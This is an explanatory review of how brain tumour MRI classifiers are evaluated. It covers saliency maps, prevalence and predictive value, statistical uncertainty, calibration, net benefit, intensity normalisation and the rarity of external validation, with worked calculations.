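Many papers on tumour classifiers include heatmaps showing which parts of a scan contributed most to the network's answer. The usual method is Grad-CAM, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) gives the calculation. The last convolutional layer of a CNN produces many small grids, called channels, each responding to a different pattern. Let *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) be the value of channel *k* at grid position (*u*, *v*), and *z* the score of the class in question.

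1. Calculate how much *z* would change if each value *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) rose slightly (the gradient).
2. Average these gradients over the grid to get one weight αₖ per channel.
3. At each position, add up the weighted channels and set negative sums to zero: *M*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)).
4. Enlarge the grid *M* to the size of the scan and colour it.

For example, if two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position where their values are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes 0.

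Most papers judge the maps by eye. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), for instance, reports that the maps for gliomas concentrate in one half of the brain, those for meningiomas near its edge and those for pituitary tumours at the centre of its base. These are the expected positions, but the paper does not compare the maps with outlines of the actual tumours.

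Asare compared heatmaps with expert tumour outlines on 165 test images, counting a hit when the map's highest point lay inside the tumour. The best combination of network and method, ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny with Grad-CAM, hit the tumour in 42 images (25.5 percent), and many others stayed below 10 percent. A randomly placed point would hit it about 1.6 percent of the time. ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny classified 98.7 percent of the Figshare test images correctly, so in most cases it gave the right answer while the map's peak lay outside the tumour.

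Grad-CAM maps are coarse, which makes this result less damning than it looks. With 224-pixel images, the last grid of such a CNN typically has 7 × 7 positions, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. A tumour that fills 1.6 percent of the image is about 28 pixels wide, smaller than one grid cell, so a peak one cell away counts as a miss.

Asare also measured the overlap between the tumour and the top 20 percent of the map, dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. If this region is the fifth of the pixels with the highest values, the average overlap cannot exceed about 0.08 for tumours this small. The Grad-CAM maps of the two CNNs reached 0.073 and 0.076, so the region contained roughly nine tenths of the tumour area and more than ten times as much other tissue. The maps find the general area of the tumour but cannot show whether the network uses the tumour or the tissue next to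 it.

Different heatmap methods can also disagree about the same network. For the transformer DINOv2-L, Grad-CAM hit the tumour in about 1 of 165 images. Asare also used occlusion, which blanks one small square at a time and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. Occlusion hit the tumour in 27.5 percent of 40 images for the same network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) studied seven methods on breast MRI and found that the order of the best two depended on how the evaluation was set up.

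A published overlap score can also be too favourable. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) describes a classifier with 96 percent accuracy, trained on Figshare slices and a second collection. The researchers turned its heatmaps into tumour outlines. For every test image, they tried cut-offs between the 70th and 97th percentile of the map and kept the one that best matched the expert's outline. Nobody can choose a cut-off this way for a new patient, who has no expert outline. The networks had also learned to outline tumours during training, so their maps do not show which parts of an image an ordinary classifier would use.

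An attribution share is also hard to interpret without a chance level. Vangala and colleagues report that about 28 percent of the attribution in their maps fell outside the brain, and take this as a sign that the network uses traces of the source. But if the area outside the brain fills 40 percent of a typical image, evenly spread attribution would place 40 percent there. In Asare's three plain transformers, 33 to 42 percent of the Grad-CAM values fell in the outer tenth of the image. If this means a strip one tenth of the width on every side, it covers 36 percent of the area, so the values are not clearly concentrated at the border. Blacking out the space outside the head lowered the accuracy of DINOv2-L, which had the highest border share, by only 0.4 points.

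Asare's maps did pass a basic check. They changed almost completely when Asare replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, so they depend on what the networks have learned. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight methods on two chest X-ray datasets, and five failed this check on one dataset and two on the other.

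Even a heatmap that depends on the weights and covers the tumour is weak evidence that the network uses the tumour, because it shows a location and not which property of the image the network used there. Sourget and colleagues make this point about glaucoma, where the maps highlighted the optic disc although the network may have used only its size. In brain MRI, a map centred on the pituitary looks the same whether the network uses the tumour or just the level of the slice. A heatmap also cannot separate the tumour from a blur or brightness shift that affects the whole image, because such a change has no specific location.

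Heatmaps are more useful when they look wrong, because a plausible map doesn't point researchers to a fault they can correct. In *Automatic brain tumor grading from MRI data using convolutional neural networks* (2018), heatmaps showed that the network relied on the brain's border, a problem Pitarch and colleagues also describe, and the researchers could then correct it. *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumour Classification* (2026) reports Grad-CAM maps concentrated on visible tumours and confidence scores of 0.999 under an ordinary split, but adds that tests designed to prevent leakage changed the overall picture.

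### What to infer when the results conflict

On the composite, the file test, the background classifiers and the source prediction all show that information about an image's origin is available, but blacking out the space outside the head hardly affected the fine-tuned networks. This may be because the networks do not use that information, or because they use traces of the source inside the head, which this masking leaves intact.

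Images whose source suggests the wrong diagnosis can help to decide between these explanations. The composite's test folder has 96 such tumour images, the ones that match Br35H. A network that relied on the source alone would label all of them "no tumour". By calculation from Asare's per-class scores, ViT-L/16 gave that label to 9 of all 1,200 tumour images, EfficientNetV2-M to 23 and Swin-V2-S to 50. Even if all of these errors were among the 96 images, the networks classified 87, 73 and 46 of them as tumours, so none of the networks relied on the source alone.

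EfficientNetV2-M may still rely partly on a link between Br35H and "no tumour". It misclassified 38 of the 96 Br35H tumours (40 percent), but only 33 of the other 1,104 (3 percent). That link doesn't explain at least 15 of the 38 errors, in which the network confused one tumour type with another. Doubtful labels and false matches to Br35H may also have contributed.

When a masking test and a heatmap disagree, the masking test deserves more weight because it measures how changing the image affects the network's answer. High accuracy with the tumour hidden is a reason to ask what else the network uses, but the network may be using medically relevant signs such as the tumour's position and the swelling around it. The result is more worrying if a radiologist cannot match that accuracy on the same images, or if the network's accuracy falls on data from another source.

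The most convincing evidence comes from data in which an image's source cannot reveal its label. The breast MRI researchers did this by mixing sources within each class. For brain tumours, one could group the many duplicates in SARTAJ, which has both tumour and tumour-free images, and then train and test on that dataset alone. Running the file test on SARTAJ first would show whether its tumour-free images also come from a different source.

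## Turning an accuracy into error rates in a clinic

Even a classifier that relies only on the tumour makes mistakes, and how often it is wrong in a clinic depends on who is scanned. In the test folder of the four-class Kaggle composite, 75 percent of the images show a tumour, while close to 1 percent of people scanned because of headaches have one.

### How often a positive result is right

The share of scanned people who have a tumour is the prevalence, π. The positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that a positive result is right, follows from the prevalence, the sensitivity *Se* and the specificity *Sp*:

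PPV = *Se* × π / [*Se* × π + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − π)].

Suppose a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 96 percent. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, it finds 96 of them and raises 36 false alarms among the other 900, so 96 of its 132 positive results, or 73 percent, are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 have a tumour, a prevalence of 1 percent, it finds 9.6 of them on average and raises 39.6 false alarms, so only about 20 percent of its positive results are right. At the composite's prevalence of 75 percent, 98.6 percent are right.

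The program's accuracy is 96 percent in all three cases. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a program that always answered "no tumour" would be more accurate, at 99 percent.

At 1 percent prevalence, a program needs a specificity of about 99 percent for half of its positive results to be right. Showing that a program has such a high specificity takes many tumour-free scans. If it makes no errors on *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. In the tests by Asare, EfficientNetV2-M correctly labelled all 400 tumour-free images in the composite's test folder, so by this rule its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.75 percent. At that rate, and with its 98 percent sensitivity for tumours of any type, 57 percent of its positive results would be right at 1 percent prevalence.

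### How common tumours are in routine brain MRI

Martínez Barbero, Láinez Ramos-Bossini and colleagues (2022) examined every brain MRI that six centres in southern Spain performed for headache between January and May 2019, and found tumours in 12 of 1,041 patients (*Prevalence and Risk Factors Associated with Tumors and Other Structural Anomalies*). The paper reports this as 1.5 percent, but those counts give 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 2.0.

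Prevalence is higher where doctors already suspect cancer. *Health economic evaluation of a serum-based blood test for brain tumour diagnosis*, a British modelling study, assumes a prevalence of 3 percent among hospital patients referred for brain imaging because of suspected cancer. Among patients whom general practitioners might send directly for a scan, it assumes 0.5 percent, or 1 percent according to unpublished data from one imaging service.

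Hospitals that treat many seriously ill patients see more tumours. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,293 brain MRI reports from three Chinese hospitals, of which 892 (21 percent) list a tumour. More than half of the scans were of inpatients, and the reports may not reflect the hospitals' usual mix of cases. The table shows how the program with 96 percent sensitivity and specificity would perform in these settings.

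| Patients | Share with a tumour | Missed tumours per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite's test folder | 75% | 30 | 10 | 98.6% |
| Three Chinese hospitals | 21% | 8 | 32 | 86% |
| British referrals for suspected cancer | 3% | 1.2 | 39 | 43% |
| Headache patients in Spain | 1.2% | 0.5 | 40 | 22% |
| British primary care | 0.5% | 0.2 | 40 | 11% |

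A high prevalence can also come largely from tumours that doctors already know about. In *Automated classification of brain MRI reports using fine-tuned large language models*, Kanzawa, Yasaka and colleagues (2024) collected reports from certain days at the University of Tokyo Hospital. Their training data include 82 reports on treated tumours and 221 on patients without a tumour. A program that detects tumours adds little in the 82 treated cases, so a hospital should count undiagnosed tumours when it estimates the benefit.

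Some tumours that a program correctly finds may never harm the patient. Sunny, Amoo and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of incidental intracranial findings on magnetic resonance imaging*, combined 34 studies with 40,777 participants, mostly healthy volunteers. They estimate 11.9 tumours per 1,000 scans, rising to 34 per 1,000 at age 80, with meningiomas the most common. They warn that such findings can cause anxiety and expense, and that treating them can do harm.

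Hospital patients without a tumour may have other brain abnormalities, so a specificity measured on scans of healthy brains may not hold for them. Of the 1,041 Spanish patients, 38 had another lesion that takes up space in the skull, such as a cyst. If the program called all 38 of these tumours and kept a 4 percent false-alarm rate for the other patients without a tumour, only 13 percent of its positive results would be right, instead of 22 percent. Of the 4,293 Chinese reports, only 300 were normal, and most of the others without a tumour described conditions such as strokes, bleeding or shrinkage of the brain.

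### Errors that an average hides

EfficientNetV2-M labelled 95.6 percent of the composite's test images correctly, but its sensitivity was 84.3 percent for gliomas, compared with 98.5 percent for meningiomas, 99.5 percent for pituitary tumours and 100 percent for tumour-free images. Across Asare's six main networks, glioma sensitivity was between 82.3 and 84.3 percent, so each network misclassified about one glioma in six. Each network made 71 to 88 errors, 63 to 71 of them on gliomas. Some of these may be errors in the labels, since many involve the doubtful gliomas that match Br35H.

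Accuracy counts every error equally, but the cost to the patient depends on which classes the network confuses:

- **Glioma labelled "no tumour" (8 to 41 images per network).** If a clinic relies on the label, the patient may wait longer for a diagnosis. Martínez Barbero and colleagues note that a delay usually rules out surgery for malignant tumours.
- **Glioma labelled meningioma (29 to 58 images).** The scan still shows up as abnormal, so a radiologist can correct the type. The danger is that doctors treat the case as less urgent, because most meningiomas are benign and small ones often need only monitoring.
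- **Meningioma labelled glioma.** The patient may be told of a probable cancer and have surgery or a biopsy sooner than necessary.
- **Pituitary tumour labelled "no tumour".** Hormone problems or loss of sight may progress although they are often treatable.
- **Healthy brain labelled as a tumour.** The patient faces further scans and a period of worry.

Networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they miss a tumour, the most dangerous of these errors. EfficientNetV2-M was the most accurate of the six networks, but it labelled 23 tumours "no tumour", compared with 9 for ViT-L/16.

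The kind of error can also change on new data. MedSigLIP-448 labelled about 2 percent of the composite's tumours "no tumour". On the *BDNeuro-MRI* images outside the composite, where its accuracy fell to 77.6 percent, it did so for about 324 of 1,453 tumour images, or 22 percent, and these made up most of its 375 errors. A hospital can calculate such rates for its own mix of patients if a paper publishes the full confusion matrix, which counts every combination of true and predicted class.

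### How uncertain a percentage is

Suppose a network labels 73 of 76 test images correctly, the number that Vangala and colleagues held out from the Navoneel set. Its accuracy is 96.1 percent. The Wilson interval for a proportion *p* from *n* independent cases is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Here it runs from about 89 to 99 percent, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 9.

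The formula assumes that every image is an independent test, but slices from the same patient are not independent. If a network misreads a tumour on one slice, it will probably misread it on the next. The correlation ρ measures how strongly right and wrong answers cluster within patients. With an average of *m* slices per patient, the variance of the accuracy is about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what the formula gives. This factor is called the design effect.

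The Figshare dataset has 3,064 slices, about 13 per patient. If every slice is treated as independent, an accuracy of 96 percent has a margin of error of 0.7 points either way. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between results for slices from the same patient, the design effect is about 7.1, so the slices are equivalent to about 430 independent ones and the margin grows to 1.8 points. If all of a patient's slices were right or wrong together, the margin would be 2.5 points. The margin is wider still when some patients have unusually many slices.

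The patient bootstrap draws whole patients instead of slices, so it accounts for this clustering without assuming a value for the correlation. Li and Oluwadare used it to compare the two kinds of split. They drew separately within each tumour type, which kept the number of patients of each type the same in every draw. A comparison of two networks must use the same draws for both, so that a difficult patient counts equally against each.

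Asare drew test images instead of patients, so the interval of 94.5 to 96.6 percent for EfficientNetV2-M is probably too narrow.

The patient bootstrap reuses predictions from already trained networks, so it leaves out the variation from retraining. In Li and Oluwadare's replications, balanced accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points. The bootstrap also fails when a network makes no errors. If a network were right on every slice from 47 patients, every draw would give 100 percent. The Wilson interval for 47 out of 47 patients starts at a more realistic 92 percent.

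### One answer per patient

A doctor needs one result for the patient, not one for each slice. If all the slices show the tumour, as in the Figshare set, a program can average the probabilities over the patient's slices and choose the class with the highest average. For example, a network might give three slices glioma probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.45, and meningioma probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.50. A majority vote would choose meningioma, but averaging would choose glioma, with 0.58 against 0.37 for meningioma.

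Scoring patients instead of slices also makes the uncertainty easier to calculate, because patients are independent. If the combined answer is right for 224 of 233 patients, the accuracy is 96.1 percent, and the ordinary Wilson interval of 93 to 98 percent is valid.

Detecting a tumour in a full scan is harder, because most slices do not show it. Suppose a scan has 20 slices and the network has a slice-level specificity of 96 percent, so it raises a false alarm on 4 percent of tumour-free slices. If the program flags a patient whenever any slice is positive, and errors on different slices are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent, of healthy patients, which is a patient-level specificity of 44 percent.

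Requiring three positive slices in a row would reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.1 percent under the same assumption. The real rate would be higher, since errors on neighbouring slices tend to occur together. The rule would also miss every tumour that appears on only one or two slices, such as a 1-centimetre tumour in scans with slices 7 millimetres apart. Researchers should choose the rule on validation patients and report sensitivity and specificity per patient, with small tumours listed separately.

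### Whether the stated confidence is right

A network also gives a probability with each answer, and a clinic could use it to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. This works only if the network is calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 90 percent are right about 90 percent of the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. A program sorts the test images into bins by the probability of the predicted class, usually 15 bins of equal width, and calculates

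ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of images in bin *b* and *N* the total. For example, suppose 150 images have an average confidence of 0.98 and 96 percent of them are right, while 50 images have an average confidence of 0.80 and 70 percent are right. The ECE is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.04.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. On four equally common classes, a program that always gave each class a probability of 25 percent would be right 25 percent of the time, so its ECE would be 0. The Brier score penalises such answers. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and then averages over all images. If a network gives glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.17 if the tumour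 is a glioma and 1.03 if it is a meningioma. The program that always answers 25 percent would score 0.75, and a perfect one would score 0.

Image-level splits make calibration look better than it is. The table gives the results of Li and Oluwadare for their four networks.

| Network | ECE, patient-level | ECE, image-level | Brier score, patient-level | Brier score, image-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
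| ResNet50 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.088 | 0.022 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.105 | 0.039 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.099 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

The calibration error was four to nine times as large on new patients as on patients whose other slices were in the training data, probably because the network's accuracy falls on new patients but its confidence stays high.

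A classifier's calibration can be much worse on data from another source. Asare measured the ECE on the composite's test folder and on the *BDNeuro-MRI* images that had no near-duplicate in the composite.

| Network | ECE, composite | ECE, *BDNeuro-MRI* |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.043 | 0.056 |
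| Swin-V2-S | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 0.039 | 0.205 |

If MedSigLIP-448 was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.205 at 78 percent accuracy means that its average confidence was about 98 percent, so a doctor would have had little warning of its errors. Its AUC on these images was still 0.98, so it ranked them well for each class, but its probabilities were no longer on the right scale.

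Vangala and colleagues found a much smaller change. The average ECE of their nine networks was 0.044 on the composite and 0.048 on the SARTAJ images outside it. Six of the nine were better calibrated on SARTAJ, with ECEs of only 0.012 to 0.022, although all six had lower balanced accuracy there than on the composite. One explanation is that the SARTAJ classes are unequal in size. ECE is based on plain accuracy, so a network can be well calibrated overall but do badly on a small class.

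### Why temperature scaling did not solve the problem

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a network's confidence. It divides the class scores by a number *T* before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme and a *T* below 1 makes them more extreme, but the predicted class stays the same. With *T* = 0.6, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

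Asare chose *T* for each network by minimising the loss (the average of −ln *p*) on the validation images. The networks had been underconfident on these images, partly because Asare trained them with label smoothing, which sets a target of less than 100 percent for the correct class. The temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68, which made the networks more confident.

On the composite's test folder, temperature scaling lowered the ECE in eight of nine training runs. But the average of −ln *p* got worse in all nine, and the Brier score got worse in eight and stayed the same in one. The temperatures made the networks too confident on the test images because the networks were less accurate on them than on the validation images.

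Scaling could lower the ECE because most answers were right and the network's confidence in them was too low. But it also raised the network's confidence in its wrong answers, which the other two measures penalise heavily. In the example above, if the third class is the correct one, scaling lowers its probability from 0.09 to 0.03 and raises −ln *p* from 2.4 to 3.5. The ECE of 0.205 for MedSigLIP-448 was also measured after scaling. A temperature fitted on one collection corrects the network's confidence only for images like those in that collection.

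Another way to use confidence is to send the least certain images to a radiologist. When Asare set aside the 10 percent of the composite's test images that EfficientNetV2-M was least confident about, the network's accuracy rose from 95.6 percent on the full set to 97.0 percent on the rest. About 43 of its 71 errors were among the remaining images.

### Weighing missed tumours against false alarms

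Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one number by stating how many false alarms are acceptable for each tumour found. Asare applied it to a hypothetical triage decision: whether a radiologist should read a scan sooner because the network suspects a tumour of any type. The clinic first chooses a threshold probability *p*ₜ, above which it would move a scan up the queue. The net benefit is

NB = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ),

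where TP is the number of tumours moved up, FP the number of tumour-free scans moved up and *n* the total number of scans. With a threshold of 10 percent, the clinic accepts nine unnecessary priority readings to bring forward one tumour. Asare considers thresholds from 5 to 30 percent reasonable for this decision, because reading a scan early costs little compared with reading a tumour late.

Asare reweighted the test results to a prevalence of 10 percent and corrected the networks' probabilities to match. The correction multiplies each class's probability by its share in the clinic divided by its share in the training data, then rescales the products to sum to one. If a network trained on 75 percent tumours gives a scan an 80 percent chance of showing a tumour, the corrected chance at 10 percent prevalence is 13 percent. The correction assumes that tumours and healthy brains look the same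 in the clinic as in the training data and that only their proportions differ.

At this prevalence, a perfect program has a net benefit of 0.100. With a threshold of 10 percent, moving up every scan or none has a net benefit of 0. The five networks in Asare's results table scored between 0.096 and 0.099. Per 1,000 scans, EfficientNetV2-M missed 2.2 tumours and raised no false alarms, while ViT-L/16 missed 0.7 and raised 4.5 false alarms. ViT-L/16 therefore had the higher net benefit, despite its lower accuracy.

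A program with a fixed yes-or-no answer has a positive net benefit only if its positive predictive value, which depends on prevalence, is above the threshold. With 96 percent sensitivity and specificity at 1 percent prevalence, that value is 19.5 percent, so a clinic with a threshold of 20 percent would do slightly better ignoring the program.

Asare warns that these results are not evidence of clinical utility. The analysis used single images from existing collections and did not measure patient outcomes or radiologists' workflow. Asare also calls the curves an upper bound, because nearly all the tumour-free images come from one source.

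Vangala and colleagues trained decision trees on file properties alone, and the trees reached a balanced accuracy of 95.9 percent. When the threshold equals the prevalence π, the net benefit simplifies to π × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1). At a prevalence and threshold of 10 percent, the trees' net benefit would therefore be 0.092, close to the networks' scores.

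## What tests on other hospitals' scans have found

A classifier's error rates can change at a new hospital even if the tumours there are the same, because the images differ. The numbers in an MRI file have no unit, unlike those in a computed tomography (CT) scan, which follow a fixed scale with water at 0. A scanner may store healthy white matter as 400 in one patient and 900 in the next, depending on the receiving coil and the amplification. Only the differences between tissues within an image carry information, and these also depend on how the hospital scans.

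### Why the same tumour looks different elsewhere

In every sequence, brightness depends on how fast the tissue recovers after a radio pulse and on when the scanner records the signal. Hospitals choose these timings themselves, so a tumour can stand out from the surrounding brain on one T1 protocol and barely show on another. Several other differences have similar effects:

- Tissue recovers more slowly in a 3-tesla scanner than in a 1.5-tesla one, so the same timings produce a different picture.
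- Contrast agent leaks into a tumour gradually. How brightly the tumour lights up depends on the dose and on the minutes between injection and scan.
- A thick slice averages the tissue inside it. If a metastasis 3 millimetres thick has a brightness of 200 and the brain around it 100, the metastasis appears as 200 in a thin slice and as 150 in a slice of 6 millimetres.
- Each manufacturer's software reconstructs the image in its own way, smoothing or sharpening edges.

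Patients also differ between hospitals. A centre that operates on brain tumours sees few of the cysts, strokes and normal scans that are common at a general hospital, and many of its patients have already had surgery. Adjusting the images cannot correct for these differences.

### What intensity normalisation corrects

Intensity normalisation puts the brightness values of different scans on a common scale. The simplest version, the z-score, subtracts the brain's average brightness μ from each voxel's brightness *x* and divides by the standard deviation σ, giving *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ. If one scanner stores every value twice as high as another, the z-scores are the same.

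This removes a difference that affects the whole image equally, but not one that affects only some tissues. Suppose white matter, grey matter and an enhancing tumour have brightness values of 100, 80 and 150 at hospital A. Hospital B's scanner doubles all values, but its staff scan sooner after the contrast injection, and the three tissues come out at 200, 160 and 240. Halving hospital B's values makes its white and grey matter match hospital A's, but gives the tumour a value of 120 instead of 150. A network trained on tumours with a value of 150 may classify it as a different kind of tumour.

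A tumour's z-score also depends on its size. If a tumour of brightness 200 is added to a brain with an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, its z-score is about 4.4 when it fills 1 percent of the voxels. When it fills 10 percent, it raises both the average and the standard deviation further, and its z-score is only about 2.5. The white-stripe method avoids most of this by using only normal-looking white matter as the reference. Histogram matching reshapes the whole distribution of brightness values to fit a reference scan, which can dim a large bright tumour if the reference has none.

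The choice of normalisation method affects segmentation. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jiménez-Partinen and colleagues compared four normalisation methods and no normalisation on scans of glioblastoma, multiple sclerosis and epilepsy. Dice varied by about 3 percent for nnU-Net, by 6 percent for a second network and by more for a transformer. These differences are as large as many reported gains from new network designs. The experiment did not test classifiers.

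Harmonisation is meant to remove the differences between hospitals' scans. One approach estimates the average and spread of each image feature at every hospital and adjusts them to common values. This works only if the hospitals have similar patients. If one treats mostly glioblastomas and another mostly slow-growing gliomas, part of the difference between their averages comes from the disease, and the correction removes that too. The method also needs a set of scans from a new hospital before it can correct the first patient's scan.

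Another approach is to vary the training images so that the network learns to ignore scanner differences. Among 79 studies for which Almudaimeegh and colleagues could extract training details, 82 percent flipped or rotated their images, although a flipped image still looks as if it came from the same scanner. Far fewer used harmonisation or imitated other scanners.

More varied training images can improve a CNN's performance on external scans. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, describe a CNN by Brugnara and colleagues that detects multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI. Its AUC on external scans was 0.836 with ordinary training and 0.933 when the training set also included synthetic images from a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce realistic pictures.

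### How rarely researchers test at another hospital

Almudaimeegh and colleagues reviewed 117 experimental studies on brain tumour MRI published between 2017 and May 2026. Only 15 (13 percent) report a test on an independent hospital or dataset. Among the 28 classification studies in their quantitative comparison, 19 report accuracies above 98 percent on the Figshare or Kaggle images, but only four did any external validation. A single reviewer chose and rated the studies, so another reviewer might have judged some differently, but external tests are so rare that this would not change the overall finding.

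The review reports a loss of 2.5 to 15 percentage points on external data. This range is hard to apply to a classifier because it's unclear which tasks it covers. The abstract gives it as a finding about the whole field, right after a set of Dice scores, while the main text places it among the classification results. If the range covers both segmentation and classification, it mixes points of Dice with points of accuracy. If it covers only classification, it rests on at most four studies.

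The one example the review describes in detail has further problems. A network by Guan and colleagues scored above 98 percent on a four-class benchmark and 93.18 percent on a separate three-class set, so the number of classes changed along with the data. If the two sets were the Kaggle composite and Figshare, the most common four-class and three-class collections, they also shared many patients, and the true loss in accuracy would be larger. For segmentation, the review estimates that Dice falls by 3 to 5 percent when networks trained mainly on North American and European scans are tested on the African BraTS cases.

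Other reviews also found few external tests. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (Haj Qasem, Al Sariera and colleagues, 2026) found that most studies use a single dataset or institution, few cohorts include a wide range of scanners, and prospective tests in clinics are very rare. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms*, a review of cancer models in general, lists 51 papers on primary tumours, of which three diagnose brain tumours from MRI. One of the three tested 1,039 patients, and the other two tested 45 between them.

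Results from radiology as a whole give a rough idea of what to expect. Suleman and colleagues cite a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in which 81 percent did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. Their own review covered six CT and MRI studies from 2022 to 2025, none on brain tumours. Four of the six reported an AUC for both internal and external tests, and the median loss among those four was only about 0.03.

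A small change in AUC can still come with many more false alarms. One of the six studies tested a CNN for neck fractures on an older group of patients. Sensitivity was 85 percent in the internal test and 86 percent in the older group, but specificity fell from 94 to 70 percent. That meant 30 false alarms for every 100 patients without a fracture, instead of 6. A similar fall in a tumour detector's specificity would do the most harm where few patients have a tumour, such as among people scanned for headache.

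### Eighteen tumour types at four Chinese hospitals

The 1,039 patients were part of the 2022 study *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Brain Tumor Diagnosis*. Its model was trained on scans from 37,871 patients at Beijing Tiantan Hospital, by far the largest training set in this field. One network outlined the tumour on each axial slice, and a second used the outline and the scan to choose among 18 tumour types. The researchers tested the model on 300 other patients from Tiantan and on patients from three hospitals that had supplied no training data.

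| | Tiantan (internal) | Jilin | Shanxi | 301 Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 71 | 99 | 869 |
| Tumour types | 18 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 73.0% | 74.2% | 81.2% | 73.6% |
| 95% interval | 67.7–77.7 | 62.1–83.4 | 70.4–88.6 | 70.5–76.4 |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

Accuracy was at least as high at each of the other hospitals as at Tiantan, which is unusual. This is probably partly because the external test was easier. The internal test had roughly equal numbers of each tumour type, according to the researchers. Across all four hospitals, including Tiantan, 981 of the 1,339 patients had a meningioma, glioma, pituitary tumour or acoustic neuroma (a growth on the hearing nerve), which the network recognised well. If the 300 internal patients were spread evenly over the 18 types, nearly nine in ten of the external patients had one of these four.

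At 301 Hospital, the F1 score was 0.25 lower than at Tiantan, even though accuracy was about the same. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. The published values appear to be averages over the tumour types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Some of the gap may be chance, because 301 Hospital had perhaps a hundred patients across a dozen rare types.

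The paper also reports that average sensitivity fell from 0.889 at Tiantan to 0.735 at 301 Hospital. The Tiantan figure is doubtful because, with equal numbers of each type, average sensitivity should equal accuracy, which was 73 percent. It may have been calculated by counting an answer as right when the correct type was among the network's two most probable, a looser rule the paper uses elsewhere. By that rule, the network found 92 percent of gliomas and 93 percent of meningiomas across the four hospitals, but only 74 percent of metastases and 56 percent of lymphomas.

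The accuracies for the two smaller hospitals do not fit their patient numbers. No whole number of correct answers out of 71 gives 74.2 percent, and none out of 99 gives 81.2. But 46 out of 62 and 56 out of 69 reproduce both the percentages and the published intervals. The researchers therefore probably scored only 62 of the 71 patients and 69 of the 99. If so, the best external result, from Shanxi Hospital, leaves out 30 patients.

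Eleven neuroradiologists with 9 to 30 years of experience also diagnosed the 300 internal patients from the scans alone. They were right in 60.9 percent of cases on average, compared with 73.0 percent for the network, though the best of them matched it. In a second test on 1,166 other Tiantan patients, nine neuroradiologists were right in 63.5 percent of cases without the network's answer and 75.5 percent with it. The network's own accuracy on these cases, calculated from the paper's counts, was about 73 percent, so the neuroradiologists using it did only slightly better.

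Both comparisons used patients from the training hospital, where a network has its greatest advantage. The paper gives no comparable table for the other three hospitals, so it is unclear how the network would compare with their radiologists. The researchers also excluded patients with poor scans, more than one type of tumour, or a condition that imitates a tumour, such as an infection or a stroke. Every remaining patient had a tumour confirmed by a tissue sample. The result supports using the network to help identify the type of tumour once doctors have found one, but does not show how it would perform on unselected scans.

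### Networks trained on several sources

In 2021, Satrajit Chakrabarty and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis tested a three-dimensional CNN that classifies a whole contrast-enhanced T1 scan as healthy or as one of six tumour types. RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Classifies Brain Tumors with Single MRI Scan* (2021) reports an accuracy of 93.35 percent on 361 internal test scans (337 correct) and 91.95 percent on 348 external scans (320 correct). The Wilson interval for the external accuracy is about 89 to 94 percent, so the 1.4-point drop could be due to chance.

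This is the highest external accuracy among the larger studies, but the external scans showed only high-grade and low-grade gliomas. They included no healthy brains, metastases or meningiomas, so the test could not measure how often the classifier gives false alarms or confuses glioblastomas with metastases.

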